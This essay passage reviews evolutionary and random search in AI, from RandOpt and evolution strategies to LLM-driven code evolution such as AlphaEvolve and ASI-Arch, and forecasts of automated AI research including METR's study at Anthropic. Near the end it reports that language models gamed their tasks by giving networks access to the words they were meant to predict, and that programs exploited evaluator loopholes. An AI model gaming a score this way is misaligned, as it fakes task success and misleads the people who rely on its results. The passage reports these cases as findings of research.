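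Gan and Isola tried random guessing with a method called RandOpt. It creates up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, keeps the 50 that score best, and has them vote on each answer. It uses no gradients or successive generations. With equal computing for training, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning and evolution strategies on tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. The comparison somewhat favors RandOpt, because it runs 50 models for each question while the reinforcement-learning baselines usually answered once. Gan and Isola also found that some of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

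A much smaller experiment helps explain the result. The researchers trained a small network to continue curves, then made 1,000 random changes to it and tested each altered version on a straight line. Without pretraining, the changes hardly affected the network's output. After pretraining on waves, lines and several other shapes, different changes produced different plausible curves, and some fitted the line well. After pretraining on lines alone, the network already continued the line almost perfectly, so the random changes brought no improvement.

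Pretraining makes good candidates far more common, much as human designers did when they built the search spaces for neural architecture search. Gan and Isola recall that Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio found in 2001 that random guessing solved some benchmarks of the day, and took this to mean that the benchmarks were too easy. Similarly, adapting a language model to Countdown seems easy once gradient descent has produced a strong model.

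### Progress from worse offspring

The small population remained puzzling, and the explanation makes the method look less like evolution. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that for much of a training run all 30 copies did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. A search that kept the best candidate would have stopped improving at that point.

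The method still works because it compares the copies with one another, and a large random step, though damaging in any direction, does less damage in a good one. Suppose the original scores 60 and three copies score 50, 52 and 54. The method weights each copy by how many standard deviations its score is from the copies' average, which gives −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The original therefore moves a little toward the third change and away from the first, although both changes made it worse.

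Dailey and colleagues also worked out why 30 copies are enough. In a simplified mathematical model, the average movement in the useful direction does not depend on the size of the population. A larger population reduces only the sideways movement, which is about √(d/N) times the useful movement for d parameters and N copies. With seven billion parameters and 30 copies, the network moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as in the useful direction. This does little harm because most directions hardly affect performance, so larger populations add little to each step.

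Dailey and colleagues compared the full method with a version that followed only the best of the 30 changes, scaled down to a normal step. That version also improved, but clearly less. Averaging over all the copies therefore matters more than selecting the best one, whereas Koza's method depended on selection. They regard the method as a new kind of optimization, distinct from gradient descent. But in their analysis the useful part of the step points along the gradient, so the method is closer to gradient descent than to breeding.

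Other work from 2026 points to limits. *Hyper-ES* (2026) warns that the sideways steps add up and can carry a model far from what it learned in pretraining, and recommends searching in fewer, better-chosen directions. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. It compares pairs of copies with opposite changes, and a pair with equal scores gives no information. If 90% of pairs tie, a search needs 29 pairs for a 95% chance that at least one doesn't. If 99% tie, it needs 299, and tuning can't make up for too small a population. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation failed for the same reason when only a perfect string earned a reward.

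Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) came closest to a test without pretraining in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. They trained a small language model from scratch with an evolution strategy, using populations of up to 1,048,576. To reduce the computation, they built each layer's random changes from two thin matrices instead of one full matrix. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, this can reduce the random numbers from a million to 2,000. With the largest population, the model needed 3.40 bits to predict each byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer they trained by gradient descent.

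That comparison overstates the case for evolution. The two networks had different architectures, and the Transformer used plain gradient descent, which usually trains Transformers poorly without careful tuning. Neither result is close to that of a useful language model, since GPT-3 needs less than one bit per byte. Sarkar and colleagues show that evolution can pretrain a language model, but they found that it needs large populations. Thirty copies are enough only after gradient descent has done most of the training.

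### How much came from better methods

Ho and colleagues tried to separate the contribution of computing from that of algorithmic progress. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which a given amount of computing becomes more effective every year. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, this amounts to a gain of about 22,000 times, though the growth in computing contributed even more.

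Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold reduction in computing. They removed individual improvements from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more computing it needed. Most improvements had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Even with generous estimates for improvements they could not test, the total reduction was less than a factor of 100.

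Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. To reach an easy target, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a Transformer, but to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Extending these curves to the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360 times, made up roughly as follows:

- The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352.
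- A better balance between data and model size accounts for a factor of 3.7. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had recommended putting most additional computing into larger models, and in 2022 DeepMind researchers found that data and parameters should grow in equal proportion.
- Everything else accounts for a factor of 2.6.

Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. By that measure, the Transformer provided 72% of the gain, and the first two changes together provided 88%. For a small laboratory limited to 10^16 operations, the decade of progress may have amounted to a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law gives in ten years.

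Scale dependence also makes the usual yearly rates of improvement hard to interpret. Suppose a company trains the same Transformer design every year with more computing. Its methods appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, even without any new inventions, but show no improvement when compared with the previous year's model.

These estimates rest on small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose writer helped produce the 22,000 figure, accepts that scale dependence matters but objects that the curves extend five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) questions the cause of that dependence, suggesting that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected computing to grow. If it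 had stalled, they might have looked for methods that work well with little computing.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured progress by training many combinations of publicly known model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better model design a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the 2025 collection had trained a classifier to pick out text that would improve a model's performance.

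The factor of 3.7 fits well with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most changes since the Transformer have been small. Patel and Han think the figure understates the value of the work on models, because much of that work made larger runs possible by keeping training stable and preventing the chips from running out of memory. They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which can absorb more text of mixed quality.

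Estimates of the overall rate remain very uncertain, and the evidence for any one figure is weak. Patel and Han's combined figure, which covers only small models and pretraining, is 1.57 times a year. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10 times a year including training after pretraining, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The factor of 3.0 that moved Cotra's date lies inside that range.

### Two readings of the success of scaling

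On one reading, the old forecasters were right about computing and wrong only about the method. Figures from Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough test of this. If nobody had improved on the LSTM, matching a typical large model of 2023 would have taken 3,360 times as much computing, or about 4 × 10^25 operations. The largest training runs of 2026 use more than that. At the recent growth rate of 4.1 times a year, going without a decade's ideas would have delayed such a model by a little under six years.

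This calculation favors the forecasters. An LSTM has to read text one token after another, so engineers can't spread its training over thousands of chips as they can with a Transformer. Companies also increased their spending so quickly because the results were good, and they would have spent less on worse methods. The LSTM was also a human invention, and it already relied on gradient descent.

Cheap computing explains less of the growth in computing use than the forecast assumed. Gundlach and colleagues report that the computing used for language models grew about ten-million-fold in a decade, while Moore's law accounted for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 300,000 came from specialized chips, longer training runs and much larger budgets. Koza's group had also gained most of its speed by using more processors.

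The other reading is that human ideas made the computing useful. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote both the 2017 evolution-strategies paper and the 2012 paper that began the deep learning boom, tells the history roughly this way. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. He has a stake in this view because he has raised $3 billion for his own company. But the order of events supports him for the first two periods, since the Transformer came before the huge budgets that made it successful.

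The first reading best fits the years after 2017, when people had a method that kept improving with more computing and mostly had to enlarge it. The second is a much more convincing account of how they came to have that method. The insight claim is right about the networks' contents, because nobody could have written those billions of parameters by hand, but wrong about the learning procedure, the architecture and the choice of data, which people worked out over several decades, often by trial and error.

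## Language models as the source of candidates in evolutionary search

Language models, which are trained by gradient descent, are now used in evolutionary search. In code evolution, a language model writes or edits candidate programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best ones go into the prompts for the next round. The aim is the same as in Koza's genetic programming, but the language model replaces random changes as the source of new candidates. Since 2025 researchers have also used the method to look for better language models, so machines may be taking over some of the design work that people did in the earlier cases.

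### How code evolution works

Many of these systems have used the same packing puzzle as a test. It asks for 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, and the score is the sum of their radii. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, describe the usual procedure, which on this puzzle could go as follows:

1. A person writes a starting program and an evaluator. The program might put 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and fit a small one into the gap between four of them, for a score of 2.541. The evaluator rejects any arrangement in which circles overlap or stick out of the square, and otherwise returns the sum of the radii.
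2. The system picks earlier programs from a database, favoring a mix of high scores and variety, and puts them into a prompt that asks a language model for an improved version.
3. The model returns a new program or a set of edits. It might replace the fixed grid with a standard numerical optimizer that moves and resizes the circles.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, and the database stores it with its score. The cycle then repeats.

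The best programs reach about 2.636.

Random mutation would practically never get from the grid to the optimizer. Even if the change needed only twenty particular characters, each from an alphabet of about a hundred, random mutation would need about 10^40 tries. A program with nineteen of them correct usually scores no better than one with none, which is another example of Minsky's mesa phenomenon. A language model can write all twenty at once because it has learned from human programs in which such optimizers are common.

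As a result, far more of the candidates work. In AutoML-Zero, as few as one program in 10^12 worked even on simple tasks. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026), two Claude 4.5 models suggested and programmed ways to speed up the training of a small language model, and over 90% of the suggestions ran and returned a valid result. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but pretraining on human work fairly clearly explains the gap, because it does much of the searching in advance, as it did for the random parameter changes that Gan and Isola tried.

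### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind brought the method to wide notice in December 2023 with FunSearch, which evolved short functions inside programs that people had otherwise written. Its best-known result was a cap set, a collection of points in which no three lie on a line, with 512 points in eight dimensions, 16 more than the previous record. One of its mathematical constructions still took about two million programs and cost $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing, as Smith reports in *The Little Scientist* (2026). To keep the whole population from converging on one idea, FunSearch evolved its programs on separate "islands" and periodically replaced those on the weakest islands with programs from the better ones.

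In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the company announced a successor that can evolve whole codebases. It uses two Gemini models, a fast one that proposes many ideas and a stronger one that makes more considered suggestions. The main results were these:

- AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's method of 1969, the previous best in this setting, needs 49.
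- On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. In one of these, it arranged 593 spheres in 11 dimensions so that all of them touch a central sphere without overlapping.
- A scheduling rule that it wrote for Google's data centers recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing on average.
- A better way of dividing up a large matrix multiplication made that step of Gemini's training 23% faster and shortened the training as a whole by 1%.

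The last of these comes closest to an AI system that improves itself, but the gain is modest. If making a step 23% faster shortens the whole run by 1%, the step took up only about 5% of the run, so eliminating it entirely would have saved no more than about 5%.

The matrix result also combined several methods. AlphaEvolve used evolutionary search to improve a program that looks for matrix multiplication procedures by gradient descent, and the improved program found the one with 48 multiplications. Starting from a minimal skeleton, AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to the program, including changes to its optimizer, starting values and measure of error. People had posed the problem in a form that both evolution and gradient descent could work on.

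By the following year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company was regularly using the system to help design its AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing computer memory, a job that had taken people months. It cut by 20% the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This is a company's list of its own successes and gives no failure rate, but it does describe a tool in regular industrial use. Like the tasks that suited genetic programming, these have clear objectives and automatic tests.

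### ASI-Arch and its 105 designs

In July 2025 a group based mainly in Shanghai made a much bolder claim for the method in a paper titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", after the program that beat the best human Go players. The paper, by Xu, Liu and colleagues, now has a more modest title, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025). It describes ASI-Arch, a system that looks for new forms of linear attention.

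A standard Transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at each token, so doubling the length only doubles the work. The hard part is deciding what the memory should store and how to correct it.

In ASI-Arch, language models propose a design, write the code, start the training and analyze the results. The fitness function averages the improvement in loss, the improvement on benchmarks, and another language model's score for the design. The search ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million parameters. In 1,350 of them, the new design beat DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. The researchers retrained about 150 of these designs at 340 million parameters and judged 105 to be better than existing designs.

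Five designs were then tested at 1.3 billion parameters, 65 times the earlier size. The best averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human design. It was therefore still ahead at the larger size, but by less than one percentage point. The weakest of the five scored 51.11%, behind Mamba2. Gated DeltaNet, which people had designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 50.46%, below DeltaNet itself, so differences of this size may depend on how a particular laboratory trains its models.

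The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. Xu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text. With the same amount of computer time, DeltaNet could have been trained on 21% to 48% more text than the new designs, which might have narrowed the gap.

Xu and colleagues stress that the number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, so that more computing reliably brought more discoveries. But a search that learned nothing would also produce a straight line. If every experiment has the same 6% chance of yielding a successful design, 1,773 experiments yield about 105, at a steady pace. The average of the 50 best designs also kept rising, as it would in a random sample that kept growing. Comparison with a run of proposals made without feedback would have shown how much the system learned.

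The group also asked a language model to trace where the design ideas came from. It attributed 51.7% to a knowledge base that the group had compiled from about 100 human papers, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments, and 10.1% to neither. For the 105 successful designs, it attributed only 6.6% to neither. A follow-up, *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), extended the approach to the choice of training text and to rules for reinforcement learning. Models trained on text that the evolved procedure had cleaned scored 3.96 points higher on average. This system also starts from a base of human knowledge, which speeds up its early progress.

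### Autoresearch and a team of 16 agents

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called autoresearch in 2026. A single agent edits the training code of a language model with about 50 million parameters, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts new text better. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues report in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) that the agent reached about 0.978 bits per byte in fewer than 100 trials, compared with about 0.991 for the default settings, an improvement of a little over 1%. This score doesn't show whether an edit that helps a small model during its first five minutes of training would also help a large one.

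In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026), Liu, An and colleagues used stronger agents and checked their result at a larger size. They set 16 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to improve on Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent human design. Each agent had a written profile of a different scientific specialty, such as Bayesian filtering or streaming algorithms, and kept its own notes. Each round, a formula picked one agent to make a proposal, favoring agents with recent successes but giving less-tested ones a chance. Two reviewing agents could reject the proposal before training began. Over 80 rounds, the team trained and scored 63 designs of about 150 million parameters.

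The best one, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second, smaller memory that supplies the same background information to every query. One agent introduced this memory, a second changed what it represents, and a third changed the size of its corrections. The next revision updated the main memory first, which improved word prediction but hurt retrieval, the ability to find a fact earlier in a text. Because of that failure, another agent decided to update the background memory first. This process is more like Turing's experimenter tracing the cause of a weakness than like Koza's crossover.

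Liu and colleagues then trained both designs at 1.3 billion parameters, with equal computing for each:

| Test | Human design, 150 million | New design, 150 million | Human design, 1.3 billion | New design, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA (lower is better) | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions, % correct | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
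| Synthetic retrieval, % correct | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

At the larger size, the new design scored higher on every measure. This is better evidence than ASI-Arch's because the new design takes no more compute to train. But its lead in retrieval shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4, and it had led by 21 points on the shortened retrieval test that guided the search. The search had evidently produced a design that suited its own test especially well, much as the search run by Fogel, Owens and Walsh produced machines that scored well on prime numbers in an easy way.

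People chose that test, and their choice affected what the agents found. When Liu and colleagues scored designs on word prediction alone, as autoresearch does, the search produced a network that was much better on LAMBADA and worse on everything else. They also fixed the networks' depth and width and excluded designs that trained more than 20% slower than the original.

Other experiments in the study varied how the team was organized. The winning design scored 1.04 on the search's combined measure, while the best design scored 0.54 in a run without the scientific profiles, 0.56 without private notes, and 0.76 when the agents simply took turns. Each figure is the best result of a single run, so luck could account for part of the difference.

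### Plain sampling as a baseline

Code evolution needs testing against simple methods, as Minsky tested Friedberg's learner and Li and Talwalkar tested neural architecture search. Gideoni and colleagues, two of whom have worked at Sakana AI, compared two very simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, Sakana's own code-evolution system. The first method sends a language model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. The second, sequential method generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, asks for a new batch, and repeats. Neither method favors higher-scoring programs during the search.

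They tried plain sampling, the sequential method and ShinkaEvolve on nine of the mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. Plain sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and tied with it on two. The sequential method beat it on four and tied on two. On ten programming-contest problems with 50 programs each, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

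The mathematical comparison is less precise than these counts suggest, because Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. It also doesn't show that plain sampling can replace AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much larger budget and more guidance from experts. In the 11-dimensional sphere problem, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402.

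The most informative result came from changing a problem instead of the search. One of the nine problems is to find the lowest possible bound in a mathematical relative of the uncertainty principle. The best value before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and every search method lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and to be easier to optimize. With the same $20, every method reached 0.3482. Their reformulation lowered the bound by about twenty times as much as the search had.

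Advice in the prompt also affects the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle puzzle includes expert hints, for example that a purely hexagonal arrangement may not be best and that a numerical optimizer can set the radii. It found the record packing in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three with a bare description of the problem. A system can therefore appear to search better than another only because its prompt contained more advice.

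Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches for "scaffolds", arrangements of several language-model calls that together answer a competition mathematics question. The chosen scaffolds scored more than 10 points lower on new questions, while hand-designed majority votes over repeated answers lost only about 5. Luck in scoring can explain the difference. The paper's figures imply that a typical evaluation has a random error of about 2.2 points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 5 points above its true level. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate partly selects for luck, the problem Real and colleagues had guarded against.

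### When feedback helps

Smith, an independent researcher working alone, found a similar pattern. Smith had built a system that made an agent follow the steps of the scientific method, from hypothesis and prediction to test and explanation. The agent's program for finding patterns in DNA beat a standard tool and ran 11 times as fast. Smith then preregistered an experiment to find out which steps had helped, and compared ten versions of the system with the best of 15 independent attempts by the same model.

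Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the independent attempts. The complete system did worse than the independent attempts while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The simplest version, which gave the agent only the problem, the evaluator and its last attempt, did best, scoring about 0.89 compared with 0.85 for the independent attempts. On a separate genetic benchmark, however, the best program from any version scored 0.877 and the best independent attempt scored 0.876.

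This evidence is narrow because it covers one language model and one task, with ten runs per version. Smith had also predicted that removing steps would not improve the system, and labels the contrary finding exploratory.

Si and colleagues found that evolutionary search clearly outperformed independent sampling. They asked GPT-5 for batches of 80 ideas for training a language model of 124 million parameters faster. From the second batch onward, the search that showed GPT-5 its earlier ideas and their results was well ahead of the one that drew every idea independently. Over ten rounds with a stronger model, their search cut the training time needed to reach a set loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. Human contestants in a public competition had already cut it to 2.1 minutes, a 17-fold speedup compared with 1.8-fold for the search.

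Separating feedback from selection makes these results easier to reconcile. Showing a model its earlier attempts often helps, as it did in Si and colleagues' search, Gideoni and colleagues' sequential method and Smith's simplest version. Elaborate rules for choosing which attempts to show have added much less. Given a failed program and its results, a language model can often infer what probably went wrong, so the search depends less on the population methods that genetic algorithms relied on.

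### Classical optimizers and a hybrid

Ferreira and colleagues compared language models with older search methods on autoresearch's task. They took 14 numerical and categorical settings from Karpathy's training code, such as the number of layers and several learning rates, and set a permitted range for each. They gave each method 24 hours of training time, enough for about 290 five-minute trials, and repeated everything three times.

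The classical methods included TPE, which estimates from past trials which settings tend to go with good scores, and CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adjusts the size and direction of its random steps as it learns. One language-model agent chose values for the same 14 settings. Another could rewrite the training code however it liked. The table gives average best scores:

| Method | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
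|---|---|
| Language model choosing settings (Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters) | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Language model editing code (same Qwen model) | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| Language model editing code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

In the fixed search space, the language model did worse than random search and hardly explored beyond its first guesses. Other language-model methods explored widely but, like random search, ran out of memory in about half their trials, even though their prompts listed the earlier failures. CMA-ES and TPE soon began avoiding settings that caused such failures.

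The language models were much more competitive when they could edit the code. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and TPE is 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between repeated runs, so Ferreira and colleagues have shown a tie. Newer models might well come out ahead. The time limit did not count the time the language models spent writing their suggestions.

The hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model did best. CMA-ES proposed every trial, but in 30% of them the language model received the optimizer's current estimates and could replace the proposal, which it nearly always did. The two probably help each other because CMA-ES keeps an exact record of what has worked, while the language model adds general knowledge of how people train Transformers.

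In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) found that language models beat random search in another human-defined space, after 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. But the paper gives the best score as 0.9245 in one table and above 0.99 in another, so the result counts for little against the controlled comparison.

### Letting the language model design the space

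In all these comparisons, people decided what the search could vary. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, gave that job to a language model. Their system, AgentNAS, works in three stages:

1. A language model studies the data and proposes up to 160 networks. The system trains them briefly and keeps the best.
2. The model splits this network into as many as 20 parts and writes up to eight alternatives for each.
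3. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm, the one behind AmoebaNet, searches the combinations.

Choosing one of eight alternatives for each of 20 parts gives 8^20, or about 10^18, combinations, as many as in the DARTS space. Random search did so well in the DARTS space in 2019 because people had filled it with good candidates. In AgentNAS, a language model supplies the candidates.

AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from classifying images to solving a fluid-flow equation. The network from the first stage already beat the best published result on 10 of them, so the language model's design contributed more than the search that followed. Evolution still helped on most tasks, though on two it found nothing better. Its largest gain was on images projected onto a sphere, where it cut the error from 45.1% to 38.7%. The main results come from one run per task, with networks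 small enough to train on a single older graphics card. Jeong and colleagues found that weaker language models could design good networks but sometimes failed to produce a working search space.

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) automated the search strategy, a different part of the design. AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve use a fixed procedure to choose which earlier programs the language model sees. AgentDiscover instead uses a coding agent that looks through a database of past attempts, decides which to revisit, writes its own tools and changes its strategy when progress stalls. On eleven mathematical and computing tasks, it matched or beat every earlier system that used the same language model. The paper cites Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" to justify automating the strategy, since a hand-written one is also built-in human knowledge. It also cites a 2026 comparison by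 Gupta and colleagues, in which none of 30 fixed strategies was reliably better than a simple baseline.

### Does search still need human designers?

Gideoni and colleagues conclude that further progress depends more on the setup around a search than on the search itself, and people usually provide that setup. The clearest support is their twentyfold gain from rewriting a problem. The other studies fit this view too. ASI-Arch drew half its ideas from a library of human papers, and Liu and colleagues' agents worked on one component of a network whose overall form people had fixed.

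But a problem formulation is only text and code, and a language model can write both. AgentNAS and AgentDiscover have already handed the search space and the search strategy to language models. When Xu and colleagues replaced a knowledge base prepared by people with one compiled by GPT-5.5, a run of 120 experiments reached a slightly higher best score, 2.55 compared with 2.52. Problem formulation could reasonably be expected to follow. A direct test would be to give a system the original uncertainty problem and see whether it finds the larger class of functions without a hint.

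The evaluator has been the hardest part to automate, because someone has to notice when a high score doesn't reflect the intended achievement. During Si and colleagues' early work, language models several times changed a network so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier studies gave high scores to programs that exploited a loophole, and had to correct those evaluators.

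The two views disagree mainly about how long people will be needed, and the evidence from 2026 favors the second view for everything except the evaluator. Neither view supports the original insight claim. Friedberg hoped that a machine could succeed without anyone understanding the task, but code evolution works because the proposer draws on a great deal of human understanding, and it works better as the proposer improves. Even if language models take over the remaining design work, search will still depend on design, done by machines instead of people.

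Good proposals matter even more because experiments take so much computing. ASI-Arch's 1,773 small experiments took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or between five and six GPU-hours each. Training a network of 1.3 billion parameters on 15 times as much text takes nearly 1,000 times as much computing, so the same search at that size would need about ten million GPU-hours. Liu and colleagues' agents reasoned about each failure before trying again, and they trained 63 designs.

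## What the record implies for forecasts of automated AI research

The code-evolution systems of 2026 still relied on people to set most of the problems and to notice when a high score was misleading. Many forecasters expect AI systems to take over those jobs within a few years, and so do all the work of AI researchers, from coming up with ideas to running experiments and drawing conclusions. Leading AI companies say they are building such automated researchers (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

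### Who expects it, and when

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, began to expect advanced AI sooner during the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were only a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

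Two weeks later Patel hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and over 50% likely that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of such an explosion within three years at 10% to 20%. His median date for full automation was 2040.

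Anthropic's company documents contain a version of the forecast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the company's safety policy for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes capabilities advancing, or expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation plausibly explains the change. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

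### What has changed since the old forecast

Like Good, de Garis and Koza, these forecasters combine a date with the claim that some growing resource will be enough, but the resource is different. De Garis and Koza were waiting for faster computers, whereas Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which the stock of computing stays fixed and AI systems keep finding better ways to use it. In that scenario, design work by AI systems makes up for a lack of computing, whereas the old forecast expected cheap computing to make up for a lack of design.

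The claim about insight has also changed. People who forecast automated research expect it to require understanding, but they expect the machine to have it. Today's models can draw on much of the published research on machine learning, and AgentNAS has shown that they can propose search spaces as well as candidates. The failures of blind search are therefore poor evidence about what these models will do. The record is more useful for judging whether research will have a trustworthy score and enough experiments, since published work doesn't supply either.

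### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public study so far of whether AI is speeding up a leading laboratory. METR, the independent evaluator of AI models that published the study, had a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time employees inside the company between mid-August and late October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

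The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends a good deal on how METR analyzed the data. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He concedes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump and an otherwise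 unchanged pace.

The cause is harder to establish than the speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing does not explain the change. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers.

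The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests another possible explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also doubled. In 2024 nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents weren't good enough. Epoch AI has found that reasoning models improve roughly two to three times as fast as others on several measures, which gives this explanation some support.

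METR's account and nostalgebraist's could both be partly right, since METR doubts that AI assistance started the acceleration. They differ over what keeps it going. If it is reasoning training, the benefit may run out, as it would with any other invention, but if it is AI assistance, better models should bring more of it.

Figures on how much the companies use AI don't settle this. Patel cites an Anthropic report that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. He also cites an OpenAI report that the heaviest tenth of users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 a day of internal coding agents to more than $7,000 over the summer. Both figures show that researchers find the tools worth using, but neither measures what they discovered with them. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal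 data to something near full automation by the end of 2027. His extrapolation assumes the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first 26%, and de Garis made a similar assumption about larger networks.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt's October 2026 summary of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

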